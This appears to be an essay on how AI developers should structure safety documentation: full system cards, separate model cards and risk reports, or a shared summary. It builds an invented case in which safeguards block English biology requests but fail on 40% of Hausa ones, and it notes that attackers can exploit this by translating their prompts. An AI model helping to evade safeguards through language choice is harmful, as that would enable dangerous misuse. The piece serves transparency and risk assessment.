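| Dropped topics | Visible to readers who compare versions | Easy to miss when a report stops appearing | Visible if the headings are fixed |
| Evidence | Readers may apply one standard to both subjects | Each report can use a suitable standard | Suitable standards, but a summary can oversimplify |
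| Confidentiality | A security review may delay ordinary results | Secrecy affects mainly the risk report | Same as for separate reports |
| Updates | One part can become outdated before the rest | Each report has its own schedule | Own schedules, but the summary needs constant care |
| Internal models | No release, so possibly no document | A periodic report can cover them | A periodic report can cover them |

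The shared summary is the best option overall because it keeps the advantages of separate reports and makes connections between them easier to see. However, it is also the option that selective reporting would undermine most, since many people will read only the summary.

The *Safety overview* that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra makes seven numbered points, with links to parts of the system card. One clearly unfavourable point is that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the overview does not mention languages, and its only remark about differences between groups of users concerns those under 18. It reports that Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether this is equally true in every language. A fixed set of headings, chosen by someone other than the developer, would have made that omission obvious.

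### An imagined model with a language gap

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model. With safeguards switched off, the model scores 57% on a biology test of 150 questions in English, below the developer's capability threshold of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 65%, so the model's true score could be on either side of the threshold.

The developer also tests the safeguards with dangerous biology requests, 99% of them in English and 1% in Hausa. All the figures are invented.

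| Result | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get past the safeguards | 2% | 40% |
| Biology questions answered correctly, safeguards off | 57% | 45% |
| Requests that produce a correct dangerous answer | 1.1% | 18% |

The last row multiplies the other two. This assumes that the safeguards are equally likely to fail whether or not the model can answer correctly, and that the test questions are about as hard as the dangerous requests. The model is less accurate on biology in Hausa, but an attacker is still about 16 times as likely to get a useful answer by asking in Hausa and translating the reply.

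Averaged across all requests, the safeguards fail about 2.4% of the time (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%), which hides the 40% failure rate in Hausa. An average weighted by use may describe a typical user's experience, but the risk assessment should use the Hausa figure because an attacker can choose the language in which the safeguards are weakest.

In one full document, the developer might put the biology score in a chapter on severe risks, the 2.4% average in a chapter on safeguards, and the Hausa failure rate in a chapter on languages. The document would contain everything needed to spot the problem, except perhaps the Hausa biology score, which the developer might never have measured. But a reader would have to connect three numbers from different chapters.

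If the documents were separate, a hospital in northern Nigeria could learn from the model card that the safeguards often fail in Hausa. A biosecurity specialist who read only the risk report would see a score just below the threshold and safeguards that stop almost 98% of dangerous requests, and might reasonably agree that the risk was low. Both reports would be accurate, but the specialist would reach the wrong conclusion because they wouldn't know about the failures in Hausa. The developer's own risk team could make the same mistake if another team ran the language tests.

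With a shared summary, the developer could put the important facts in three lines:

- The model scored 57% in biology, and the uncertainty includes the 60% threshold.
- The safeguards let through 2% of dangerous biology requests in English and 40% in Hausa, the worst result among the languages tested.
- The risk assessment does not yet account for the gap between languages.

Having to publish the last line would embarrass the developer and might persuade it to fix the problem before release. The summary would leave out how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability and why the developer set the threshold at 60%, so a specialist would still need the full risk report.

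If the developer named Hausa, attackers would know which language to try, but translating a prompt is so easy that they could find the weakness anyway. The developer could reasonably delay the release, or briefly withhold the language's name while urgently fixing the problem. If it released the model without fixing the weakness, it should tell Hausa speakers that they have less protection.

Suppose the developer cuts the failure rate in Hausa to 3% two months after release. It could update the model card and the summary the same day, but the next risk report might be four months away. Each line of the summary should have its own date so that readers can see which linked reports are out of date.
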